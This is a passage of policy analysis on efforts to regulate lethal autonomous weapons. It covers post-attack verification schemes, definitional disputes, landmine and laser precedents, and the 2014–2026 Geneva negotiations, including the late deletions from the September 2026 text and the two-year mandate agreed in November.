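Inspection is a serious problem for a binding treaty. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare it with the problem inspectors faced under a Cold War treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the similar-looking SS-25. Inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, but no comparable test exists for AI. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their code, and the American AI commission argued that governments are unlikely to let inspectors read it.

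Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, proposes checking attacks afterwards. Altmann, a physicist, first published the idea with Mark Gubrud in 2013. It works like this:

1. During an attack, the control station records what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The drone separately records when it fired.
2. Software turns each record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the record. Nobody can work back from the code to the record.
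3. The control station sends its code to the drone right after the attack. The stored code and its time stamp are evidence that the two had a working link.
4. An international body collects the codes, while the state keeps the records themselves.
5. Months later, the body asks for the records of selected attacks, recomputes the codes and checks that they match.

If a fraction *p* of the logged attacks lacks a valid operator record, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of *k* attacks is about

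1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 1%, a sample of 300 would include at least one violation about 95% of the time. But the formula works only if the state logs every attack, and a state that meant to cheat would leave out the illegal ones.

The records also can't show whether the operator thought about the target or just pressed the button. If jamming cuts the link, a drone that destroys itself on impact can't send its record first. Altmann accepts that the method needs testing and that ways to cheat it need systematic study. The method was designed for a rule requiring human control of every attack. For the ICRC's weaker rule, the records would have to show when someone activated the weapon, what area and targets they set, and where it struck.

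Investigators could examine wreckage for evidence of attacks that were not logged. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) suggests checking whether a drone could receive commands at all and watching for reactions too fast for a person. Specialists in Zaporizhzhia used a similar approach, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. They found no antennas for an operator, and they could read which kinds of object the drone was trained to attack because its computer was unencrypted. Russia could keep investigators from getting that evidence in future by encrypting the computer or adding a small explosive charge.

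Other researchers propose technical ways to verify compliance, mostly through hardware. CSET's *AI Verification* describes checking which parts of a weapon its AI chips control and monitoring the radiation the weapon's electronics give off. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests chips that could let states prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop. But these chips would provide no evidence about a second fleet that used $249 minicomputers instead. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering each autonomous system so that a later check would reveal changes to its software, but leaves how to apply this to lethal weapons for another paper.

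Even an honest state may not know whether its operators have real control. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) describes human control as a requirement but "not yet a validated interface", and calls for tests in which real operators must get a stop command through a jammed link.

The commission was therefore right that nobody can verify compliance in advance. Checks afterwards could still help governments prove they obey the rules, and might catch careless violators, but would probably miss determined ones.

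### Definitions

Opponents also argue that a treaty needs precise definitions, that the technology changes faster than diplomats can agree, and that the text would soon fail to cover new weapons or would ban useful old ones. But defining autonomous weapons by what they do avoids much of this problem. The ICRC and the Pentagon both define them this way, and their wording fits a naval mine from 1907 as well as an AI drone.

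The qualifying words are harder to define. When the ICRC first made its proposal, Scharre predicted in Defense One (2021) that the debate would turn to what makes a weapon "unpredictable". The ICRC says that weapons using machine learning are likely to count as unpredictable, especially if they keep learning after launch. But most modern image recognition uses machine learning, and a program that stops learning before launch will give the same output for the same input. It may still fail on a scene unlike any in its training. Governments would have to decide how much testing makes such a weapon predictable, and revise that standard as testing methods improve.

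The Zaporizhzhia case is borderline even with good definitions. If the Russian operators chose the petrol station and the software only picked a tank within it, the drone resembles what the directive calls a semi-autonomous weapon. If they sent it to look for any propane tank in the area, it was autonomous. Press accounts of the same investigation support both readings. The three people died because the drone failed to clear a building, so a rule about target selection alone would not address the immediate cause of their deaths.

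### Blinding lasers and landmines

Governments have banned a weapon before without setting up a system of inspection. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a protocol against lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and the United States, Russia and China all joined it. The ICRC counts it among the most successful weapons treaties because governments acted before these lasers reached the battlefield.

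They also gave up very little, since armed forces kept lasers for measuring distance, guiding bombs and damaging equipment. This shows that great powers can accept an unverified ban if the weapon is easy to do without. A drone that can find soldiers despite jamming is harder to give up, and governments may have missed the chance to act before such weapons were used in war. Ukraine's former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov told The New York Times that his country had tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea, and Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

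Landmines are a closer match technically, and the ICRC calls them rudimentary autonomous weapons. Governments restricted them in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996, with requirements such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long a mine stays active. Most then decided this wasn't enough and agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. Anti-vehicle mines stayed legal, much as the ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack tanks but not people.

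The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 mine ban treaty, which relies mainly on states' own reports to check compliance. The ICRC says that the number of mine victims has still fallen greatly, so a ban can do good without the great powers. But the ICRC also says that military powers will not give up mines before their potential adversaries do. In 2024 the United States agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a party to the treaty. The next year Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to withdraw. Members of an autonomous weapons treaty would face the same pressure to withdraw if a hostile neighbor stayed out. Compliance would also be harder to check, because inspectors can count mines in a warehouse but cannot see hidden software settings.

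Governments often accept arms control treaties they can't check. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. These figures don't measure how often governments obey these treaties.

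Wan and colleagues recommend negotiating a treaty the way governments negotiated the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs. Frustrated by the Convention's consensus rule, those governments held separate talks with a two-year deadline and the option of voting. Wan and colleagues count 111 signatories, not including the United States, Russia or China, and argue that the ban has damaged the reputations of countries that use cluster munitions. Russia and Ukraine have used them anyway. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could restrain its members and make some weapons harder to sell, but neither Russia nor the Pentagon would have to obey it.

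## The Geneva negotiations, 2014 to 2026

Governments first met to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2014. The meetings were informal for the first three years, and governments did not have to reach any agreement. In 2016 the parties created the Group of Governmental Experts, which began work the next year. Any party to the Convention can take part, and most participants are diplomats and government lawyers. Any one government can block a decision.

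### From principles to a mandate

The group first produced a list of guiding principles, ten in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019. Under these principles, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for using them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Commanders must operate the weapons within a chain of human command. Governments must check whether a new weapon would be legal, and should consider the risks of hacking and of terrorists acquiring it. The eleventh principle allows "human-machine interaction" to take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, as long as the weapon's use complies with the law. The United States could accept this principle because it did not mention human control.

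Campaigners thought the principles were too weak. Mary Wareham told VOA in 2018 that delegates had "kicked the can down the road", and blamed the United States, Russia, Israel, South Korea and Australia for preventing a more binding text. American and Russian diplomats objected to references to human control at another early session, which ran until three in the morning, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*.

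The Convention's parties hold a review conference about every five years. The December 2021 conference ended with an agreement to keep talking. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) names Russia, India and the United States among the countries that doubted the need for a treaty.

In 2023 the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea submitted draft articles that would have prohibited autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, such as ones designed to attack civilians. The draft also listed measures to help commanders use other autonomous weapons within the law of war. The seven governments intended the articles to spell out existing law, although the numbered format resembled a treaty. The Red Cross and several European governments also wanted to prohibit some weapons and regulate others, but they disagreed with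 the United States about which weapons to prohibit and whether the rules should be binding.

Late that year the parties gave the expert group a new mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In diplomatic language an instrument can be a treaty, a declaration or a set of guidelines, so governments that disagreed about a treaty could all accept the mandate. The group had until the next review conference, in November 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft in 2024 and kept revising it as governments commented. The formal meetings took up thirty days in three years.

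Support for going further grew meanwhile. In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such states, 66 of them parties to the Convention. A month later the count was 76, including 70 parties, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Those 70 are a majority of the Convention's 128 members, which would be enough in a forum that took votes.

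### The draft before the last session

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of December 18, 2025, would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects commanders cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep their use lawful, and it lists ways in which states should provide it:

- Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and with due regard for ethical considerations.
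- Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters.
- Make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.
- Keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

Parts of the Geneva draft resemble Directive 3000.09, which also limits time and area. But the directive doesn't cap the number of engagements, and it allows autonomous weapons that target people if senior officials approve. The draft combines the American term "judgment" with the "control" that campaigners wanted. Since "context-appropriate" is as flexible as the directive's "appropriate", a government could satisfy this part of the draft without having a person approve each target.

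The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted stronger rules than the draft contained, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. Even so, ICRC (2026) urged governments to adopt the draft and start negotiating a binding instrument based on it in 2027.

### Five days in September

The group's last session began on August 31, 2026. By then the chair had restored a clause calling for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, qualities that the December version did not name. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the public meetings, records the argument over that clause on September 2.

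Russia's delegate said that nobody had explained what these concepts meant or how to apply them, and that Russia could not accept them undefined. The United Arab Emirates also pointed to the lack of agreed definitions. Turkey wanted the word "adequately" back in front of "predictable", because nobody can guarantee how a learning system will behave. The American delegate objected that the law of war contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon. The United States proposed instead that states test the weapon's reliability, but only in connection with the existing rules on attacks.

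Pakistan gave the best defense of the clause. Another part of the draft called for people to judge whether a weapon's use would be lawful based on its anticipated effects. Pakistan's delegate argued that they can do this only if the weapon's behavior can be anticipated (predictability) and the weapon consistently behaves that way (reliability). After an unlawful strike, investigators need traceability and explainability to establish who was responsible.

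The first half of that argument should matter more to the United States than to most governments, because in the American view a commander can exercise judgment before launch by forecasting what the weapon will meet and do. That forecast is useless if the weapon is unpredictable. "Reliable" and "traceable" are also two of the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI. American diplomats could reply that the Pentagon can rewrite its principles, while a Geneva text might help turn the same words into law. That is a reason to avoid binding language, but Turkey's "adequately" would have dealt with the practical problem without deleting the clause.

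On Thursday morning the chair circulated a revised draft that no longer included explainability or a paragraph under which states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Turkey had asked for the paragraph's deletion the day before. The chair explained that "shall" sounded too much like a treaty to some delegations, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Germany, Austria, Brazil, Chile and others said they regretted the deletion.

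Most of them accepted the rest. Canada, Denmark, Finland and Bulgaria were ready to adopt the draft as it stood. Ukraine said it would propose minor edits at most. Norway's delegate called the draft a "razor-thin landing zone" and said that further weakening would make it hard to support. According to the United Nations transcript for that morning, the American delegate thought the draft had the right structure and was a good enough basis for moving forward. The delegate described the remaining work as "really a technical exercise" of stating the law correctly.

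The technical exercise took until early Saturday. On Friday the chair told the parties to meet again in another room at 7:30 p.m. and announced that he would stop the clock, a practice that lets diplomats work past a deadline without formally missing it. The UN's records therefore date the adoption to September 4, although Human Rights Watch puts it in the early hours of September 5.

### What negotiators removed, and when

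Three weeks later, The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had forced the removal of several safeguards on the last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* summarizes the story, which relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. The three people said the two delegations spent nearly 15 hours revising the text in a session without cameras or outside observers. The deletions included the words "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement that people review AI-identified targets before an attack.

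Readers can check most of this against the earlier drafts and the public debate. The last column of the table relies on the Post and Human Rights Watch.

| Subject | Draft of December 18, 2025 | Draft of September 3, 2026 | Adopted text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human involvement | Human judgment and control | Control and human judgment | Control and human judgment |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable | Not named | Included | Removed |
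| Explainable | Not named | Removed that morning | Absent |
| Ethical considerations | Included | Probably included | Removed |
| Legal assessment by a person | Included | Probably included | Probably removed |
| Making and stockpiling unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" | Removed that morning | Absent |
| Design and development | Included | Included | Removed |

The United Nations transcript supports the Post's account of "predictable" and "reliable". On Thursday afternoon, Peru and Stop Killer Robots both welcomed that the terms were still in the draft. The final text doesn't include them, so negotiators must have removed them between Thursday afternoon and early Saturday.

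The same is probably true of ethics. In the December version, ethical considerations appeared in the second half of a clause that began with the chain of command. On Thursday the chair said he had split what seems to be the same clause and kept the second half as a separate item, because many delegations considered it essential.

The requirement for human review is less clear. The nearest clause in the December draft called for a person to assess legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. A commander could do that before launch without seeing any target. A duty to check each target before an attack would have been much stricter, and would have conflicted with the draft's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention. The Post's sources may have been describing the December clause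 loosely, or diplomats may have tightened it in 2026. If the sources meant the December clause, the deletion removed a requirement for a person to make a legal assessment, not a requirement for someone to approve every target.

In neither case would the clause have covered Maven, because the Geneva text deals with weapons and not with separate software that recommends targets.

There is good evidence that the United States and Russia were responsible for the late changes. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters during the session that two diplomatic sources had attributed the changes to them, and that a senior diplomat thought the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Human Rights Watch also names both countries. Austria's delegate complained on September 8 of "fundamental changes" that a few unnamed delegations had brought "at last minute". But the public record doesn't show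 which of the two countries asked for each deletion, and both had support from other states on some points. Turkey wanted the paragraph on manufacturing removed, and the Emirates shared some of Russia's doubts about predictability.

Two further cuts may matter as much as the ones the Post described. The December draft said that its rules must be taken into account in the design and development of weapons as well as in their use. The United States and Russia had both asked on Wednesday to delete the later version of that paragraph, and Human Rights Watch reports that the final text does not mention design or development. The omission matters because a commander can't stop a weapon that was designed without any means of stopping it. Human Rights Watch also says that negotiators narrowed the text's legal basis from all of international law to the law of war. That could exclude human rights law,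 which is especially relevant to police and border forces.

### "Control and human judgment"

American diplomats had opposed "human control" in March. The new draft kept the phrase on human involvement but reordered its words, placing "human" before "judgment" instead of before "control". Greece told the group it preferred the earlier wording but could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control (United Nations). On Thursday, Stop Killer Robots thought the draft still recognized that humans exercise the control.

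Thursday's draft had also added "as feasible" to a paragraph on the factors to consider in exercising human judgment. Sri Lanka's delegate warned that this could turn a legal duty into an operational preference, because an army in an intense battle could say that supervision was not feasible. The fear is reasonable, since jamming often makes supervision infeasible in Ukraine.

Before the adoption, Turkey's delegate said in a statement recorded by the United Nations that "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control over a weapon. Turkey understood "must", wherever the text used it, to describe duties that states already had. It also said that the group's work should not be a step toward a binding treaty. If other governments take the same view, the September text commits them to very little. The text still gives treaty supporters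 agreed wording to start from, and any government that later denies the need for human judgment and control will have to explain why it accepted the phrase in 2026.

### A definition close to the Pentagon's

The definition may be the most useful part of the September text, since governments had discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on one. It depends on what a weapon can do, not on its intended purpose or usual use. A drone with manual and autonomous modes is therefore an autonomous weapon, and the directive treats it in much the same way.

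The text also refers to a "specific group of targets". On the last day, the chair recorded that the experts understood this to mean a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of targets and the weapon determines which objects belong to it, the weapon counts as autonomous. The Pentagon added almost exactly the same distinction to the directive in 2023.

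So American policy considerably influenced the text, even though American diplomats spent the last day cutting it. A shared definition also weakens the old argument that governments cannot regulate autonomous weapons until they agree on how to define them. However, the chair's explanation is not part of the text, and a later negotiator could dispute it.

The report ended by recommending to the review conference that the parties consider and endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group would continue its work.

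### The review conference in November

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch treaty negotiations. They wanted a treaty within a year, according to a Guardian report relayed by RBC-Ukraine. The United States wanted to allow five years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected the American timetable, saying governments can agree on a treaty in 15 months.

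The conference opened on Monday, November 16, and stalled before noon. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate, which blocked the adoption of an agenda (The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*). The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, moved the discussions behind closed doors. On Thursday the Russian delegation demanded changes to parts of the draft report unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

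Russia had used similar tactics before. At the parties' annual meeting in 2024, a dispute over the rules of procedure took up almost the whole first day, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4* records. Because of the delays in 2026, the parties also did not hold their regular review of the existing protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Some campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own weapons in Ukraine. The simpler explanation is that Russia opposed a treaty, and every day spent on procedure left less time to discuss one.

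Russia had stated its substantive position in September at the preparatory meeting, which the United Nations transcribed in *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It considered existing law sufficient and saw advantages in autonomous weapons. It also said that human control over them was important, but that each state should decide what form that control takes, which is close to the American view of "appropriate" judgment. In November the two countries differed mostly in conduct. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation stalled deliberately and did not act in good faith, whereas the Americans looked for a statement that everyone could accept.

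The American delegation also said that at a summit of Pacific Rim countries, Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. If the remark was reported accurately, the United States used a phrase that its diplomats had opposed in March, though to describe a conversation rather than to set a rule.

Israel joined the United States and Russia in opposing binding rules. The Guardian lists China among the states that supported or were willing to support a new protocol, but China had abstained on the General Assembly's resolution in October. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, called its approach "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China has previously suggested banning only a narrow class of autonomous weapons, including ones that nobody can switch off, so it could support a protocol that did not restrict most of its own programs.

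Ukraine was also willing to support a binding protocol, LB.ua reports, although it is developing autonomous drones and has tested some in battle. One possible reason is that Russia would take part in negotiating a protocol under the Convention, which might restrain both sides. Accounts of Germany's position conflict. The Guardian counts Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, along with France, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter* reports that the German foreign ministry told the news site heise it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol but did not rule out something else. France tried to build support for a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions.

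### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

Delegates finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, having argued for hours over a few words. They agreed that the expert group should "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years. According to Anews, the group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Thöni said governments would make that decision at the end of the two years.

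This goes further than the 2023 mandate, under which the group could only prepare elements of an instrument, because the group is now supposed to write the instrument itself. A mandate to "elaborate" an instrument can produce a treaty, as it did with the UN's 2024 cybercrime convention. But that mandate specified that the result would be a convention, while the Geneva mandate does not specify what form the result will take.

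A treaty would still require the experts to settle the text by consensus and then agree to recommend that it be binding. The Convention's parties would then have to adopt it as a protocol, again by consensus. Russia, the United States or any other government could block any of these decisions. If the protocol were adopted, each government would decide whether to join.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". She admitted that it fell short of Secretary-General António Guterres's goal of concluding a treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross said it "regrets" that governments missed an opportunity by failing to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

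Campaigners were more critical of the mandate. Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", and Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said it meant "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). A diplomat from a country that wants new law called the result disappointing but said it could have been much worse (Infocom).

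The diplomat's verdict seems about right. Russia nearly prevented any decision, and the two-year limit is much closer to what the seven countries wanted than to the American figure of five years. But the argument over whether the rules should be binding has not advanced since 2021, and armies will keep fielding these weapons until at least the end of 2028.

### The General Assembly votes

UN General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, but the votes on them show which governments support or oppose a text when no country can veto it.

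The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, with 152 states in favor. The second passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3 (Belarus, North Korea and Russia), with 15 abstentions, according to the civil society alliance CIVICUS. The United States voted for both. The second resolution set up consultations in New York in May 2025, which covered human rights, ethics and security risks as well as the law of war.

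The American vote changed in late 2025, the first year of the second Trump administration, when the United States voted against that year's resolution. In October 2026, 163 states supported a text calling for negotiations, nine abstained, and the United States again voted no, along with Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia. According to the ICRC's statement after the Geneva conference, this vote took place in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and sends its drafts to the full Assembly.

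The US position changed more in New York than in Geneva. The Biden administration had voted for the resolutions without supporting a binding treaty, and in 2021 American diplomats had doubted the need for one. In 2025 the United States was no longer willing to endorse a UN process that might lead to a treaty. The total in favor hardly changed, so the American vote does not seem to have led many other governments to change theirs.

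### Negotiating outside the Convention

The 163 states could ask the General Assembly to open treaty talks without waiting for 2028, or a smaller group could start its own, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. Four of the seven countries behind the November proposal, Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, have experience with the second approach because they helped lead the cluster munitions talks. Infocom reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for this option.

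Outside the Convention, negotiators could vote, so no single delegation could remove "predictable" if most others wanted to keep it. They could also restore the other text deleted in September and add the ban on targeting people that the ICRC wants. The rules could extend to police and border forces, which the Convention does not cover because it deals with armed conflict. All UN members could take part, not only the Convention's 128 parties.

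Negotiations outside the Convention would lack the countries that matter most. The United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly stay away, and China might. Russia has said that discussing the subject in other forums would be counterproductive, and Britain calls the Convention "uniquely suited" to this work. Germany might hesitate to leave a forum it has supported for years. Ukraine would have much less reason to accept limits that did not apply to Russia.

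Negotiating outside the Convention would sacrifice less than it appears to, because a protocol under the Convention would bind the United States and Russia only if they chose to join. The consensus rule lets them block rules for everyone else without obliging them to accept any. They are more likely to accept a protocol negotiated under the Convention, however, because they would have helped to write it. Both joined the Convention's ban on blinding lasers. A treaty negotiated elsewhere would probably have stronger rules but weaker membership.

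If treaty supporters leave now, Russia and the United States can say that the majority abandoned an agreed process weeks after accepting it. If they wait until the end of 2028 and the experts fail, they will have lost two years while more armies built autonomous weapons into their plans. They could reduce that loss by drafting a stronger text among themselves in the meantime. A credible alternative might also make the Geneva talks more productive, because a government that wants to shape the rules has less reason to stall if the others can finish without it. This pressure would probably work better on Britain, France or Japan than on Russia.
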